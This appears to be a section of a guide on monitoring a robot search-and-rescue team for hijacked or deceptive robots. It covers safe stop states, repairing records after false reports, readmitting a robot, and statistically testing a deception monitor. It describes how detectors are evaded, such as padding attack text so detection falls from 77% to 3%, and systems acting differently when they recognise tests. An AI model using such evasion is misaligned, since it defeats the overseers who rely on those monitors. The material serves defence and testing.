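A search team can't always wait, because an intruder may control a heavy robot near a person. If R1 drives towards the rescuer, the operator should stop it immediately, even though this warns the attacker and may destroy evidence. When there is no immediate danger, copying the logs from the operator's recorder takes little time and doesn't alert R1.

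### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping or isolating a robot can put people in danger. If the drone cuts its motors in the air, it will fall on whoever is below. If R1 stops in a doorway, it may block the rescuer's way out, and if it stops on a weakened floor, its weight may bring the floor down. If R1 is relaying the rescuer's radio, isolating it would cut her off when she most needs instructions.

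The plan should therefore give each machine a safe state for each part of its work:

- The drone lands at the nearest clear spot, or hovers if there isn't one.
- R1 backs out of a doorway before it brakes.
- A robot carrying a casualty holds the load steady until a person takes over.
- A robot that relays messages hands this job to another machine before it disconnects.

These commands work only if R1 still obeys. A hijacked robot may report that it has stopped while it keeps driving, so the operator needs a separate switch that cuts power to the wheels, and a camera to confirm that they have stopped. The switch shouldn't cut power to an arm that is holding up a beam.

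Protective responses can also do damage when they work as designed. At Natanz, valves isolated any vibrating centrifuge so that engineers could replace it. Langner explains that when several centrifuges in the same group were isolated, gas pressure rose in the others. The attackers exploited this by closing the valves and blocking the exhausts that normally relieved the pressure. An attacker who knows that the team isolates any robot after two alarms could trigger alarms about R2, leaving the hijacked R1 as the only robot still searching. Before the operator isolates a second machine, she should check what the team would lose and who would gain.

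### Repairing the map and readmitting R1

Disconnecting R1 doesn't remove its false reports from the team's records. R2 may have planned a route using R1's map, and the operator may have told the rescuer to skip a room that R1 had "cleared". *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes the same problem in intelligence agencies that use AI systems to help write assessments. Fixing a system doesn't correct the judgements it has already influenced, so an agency needs to know which products each system helped shape in order to decide which judgements to reopen.

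The search team should therefore record who supplied each map entry, who confirmed it and which decisions used it. Suppose the drone confirmed R1's report on room 1 at minute 4 and an alarm about R1 came at minute 10. The team can keep using that report, but it should mark everything else from R1 as unverified, including reports from before minute 4, because one true report doesn't show when an attacker took over. It should then recheck rooms in order of danger, starting with any that the rescuer is in or about to enter, then those she skipped.

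The team shouldn't delete R1's unverified reports. Some may be true, and the pattern of false ones may show what the attacker wanted. For example, if R1 reported truthfully on every room except the three beside the closed store, the team should search that area next.

If R1 had an ordinary fault, it can return once somebody has fixed the part and tested it. Recovering from a takeover requires many more steps. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the CISA playbooks, these include rebuilding the system, replacing altered files with clean ones, installing security updates and changing passwords. The organisation also looks for signs that the attacker is reacting, then reconnects the system, tests it and keeps monitoring it. A 20-minute search leaves no time for this, so R1 should normally stay out until the next mission.

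When R1 returns, it should at first do only work that another teammate can check. DASH, the simulated surveillance system, restored full trust after one passed bait task, which is far too little evidence. A robot that lied in 26% of its room reports would still give ten true reports in a row 5% of the time. R1 also shouldn't be able to recognise the tests, since Graves warns that monitoring loses its value once the subject can put on an act for it. She recommends rechecking AI systems periodically, as agencies do with cleared officers, because both the system and the threats to it can change.

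The team also needs to attend to the operator's trust after a repair. She may keep rejecting R1's reports, or go back to accepting them all because the screen is green. The team should tell her what went wrong, what it changed and which tests R1 has passed, then show her how R1's new reports compare with independent checks. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned which AI models to trust only when they saw the correct answers.

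The team should also repair the damage from a false accusation. If a slow clock caused the alarm, the team should tell everyone that R1 was honest and correct the records. This matters even more if the accused teammate is a person. An accused operator should learn what the evidence was, have a chance to explain it and get written confirmation when the investigation clears her.

### An acceptance test

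A team should test its monitor together with the people who use it, in full searches, before relying on it. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a University of Virginia project, offers a model for part of this test. The project staged cyberattacks on simulated drone missions and recorded how pilots confirmed a problem and which recovery they chose. Better recoveries took more time away from the mission.

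The search team's test should mix four kinds of run in random order.

| Run | How to stage it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Include permitted detours, dust and lost messages | False alarms |
| Plan change | Give R1 a new goal without telling the operator | Whether she learns that the corridor is unfinished |
| Exception | Cover R1's laser or jam a wheel | Whether the team finds the fault and doesn't call it deception |
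| Deception | Have a test team send R1 elsewhere while it reports normal progress | Whether the alarm comes before the rescuer relies on the report |

Operators should know that tests will happen, but not their timing, number or type. A safety officer who knows the schedule must be able to stop any run, and the "unsafe" rooms should contain no real hazard.

The team should score each kind of event separately, since a monitor can have a good average score if it catches every jammed wheel but no lies. For each kind, the team should measure the detection rate, the false alarms per hour, and the delay from the start of the event to the alarm. It should report the average delay together with the detection rate, because missed events have no delay and a monitor that catches only the easy cases will look fast. For deception, the share of alarms that arrive before the rescuer reaches the door is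 more useful than the average delay.

If the monitor catches all 30 staged deceptions in a small test, its true miss rate could still be close to 10%. A monitor that misses 9.5% of deceptions has a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of catching all 30.

| Trials with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Thirty trials split evenly among plan changes, exceptions and deception give only ten of each. If the monitor misses none, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 26% for each kind. With 30 trials of the same kind, the limit is about 10% with no misses and about 15% with one.

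Measuring the false alarm rate also takes long tests. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *T* hours of ordinary searching, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*T* per hour. To show that the rate is below one every ten hours, the team needs 30 hours without a false alarm, or 90 searches of 20 minutes. Abbasi and colleagues likewise report bounds for a detector that flagged none of 825 harmless runs. They give its false alarm rate as at most 0.4% rather than zero, and its precision at a 2% attack rate as at least 77% rather than 100%.

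The team should calculate precision from the measured rates and a realistic frequency of deception, because staged events are far more common in the test than deception is in real use. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

Their results also show why the test needs unfamiliar conditions. When they hid the names of all the tools the agents used, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. The detectors they trained on one collection of runs did no better than chance on another, even though one type was almost perfect when trained and tested within that second collection. An existing monitor that checked whether each action served the user's request worked on both collections, but with one of the two language models tested, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false at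 a 2% attack rate.

Attackers can exploit whatever a detector relies on. One detector had learned to associate short text with attacks, so when Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that carried the attack, its detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still work on the agents. For R1, the test team should include attackers who know the monitor's rules and try to get round them, for example by keeping every false position just inside the permitted error.

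### Signs of a failing monitor

A monitor that passed its acceptance test can get worse when the team changes a robot, a site or a piece of software. The team should repeat the relevant trials after each change and look for these signs between tests:

- Harmless alarms are more frequent than the threshold allows, which suggests that conditions no longer match the recordings behind it.
- Alarms almost stop after a move to a new site, although the searches are no easier.
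- The monitor stays silent when somebody covers a sensor or plants a false report as a routine check.
- Two supposedly independent checks nearly always agree, including when they are wrong.
- The operator confirms alarms within a second or two, without opening the image.
- Somebody has muted an alarm and nobody can say why.
- The team learns of serious events from outsiders or from later searches of its logs, as Anthropic did with the false police tip that it found after 72 days.
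- Nobody has checked a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, so nobody knows how many events the monitor misses.
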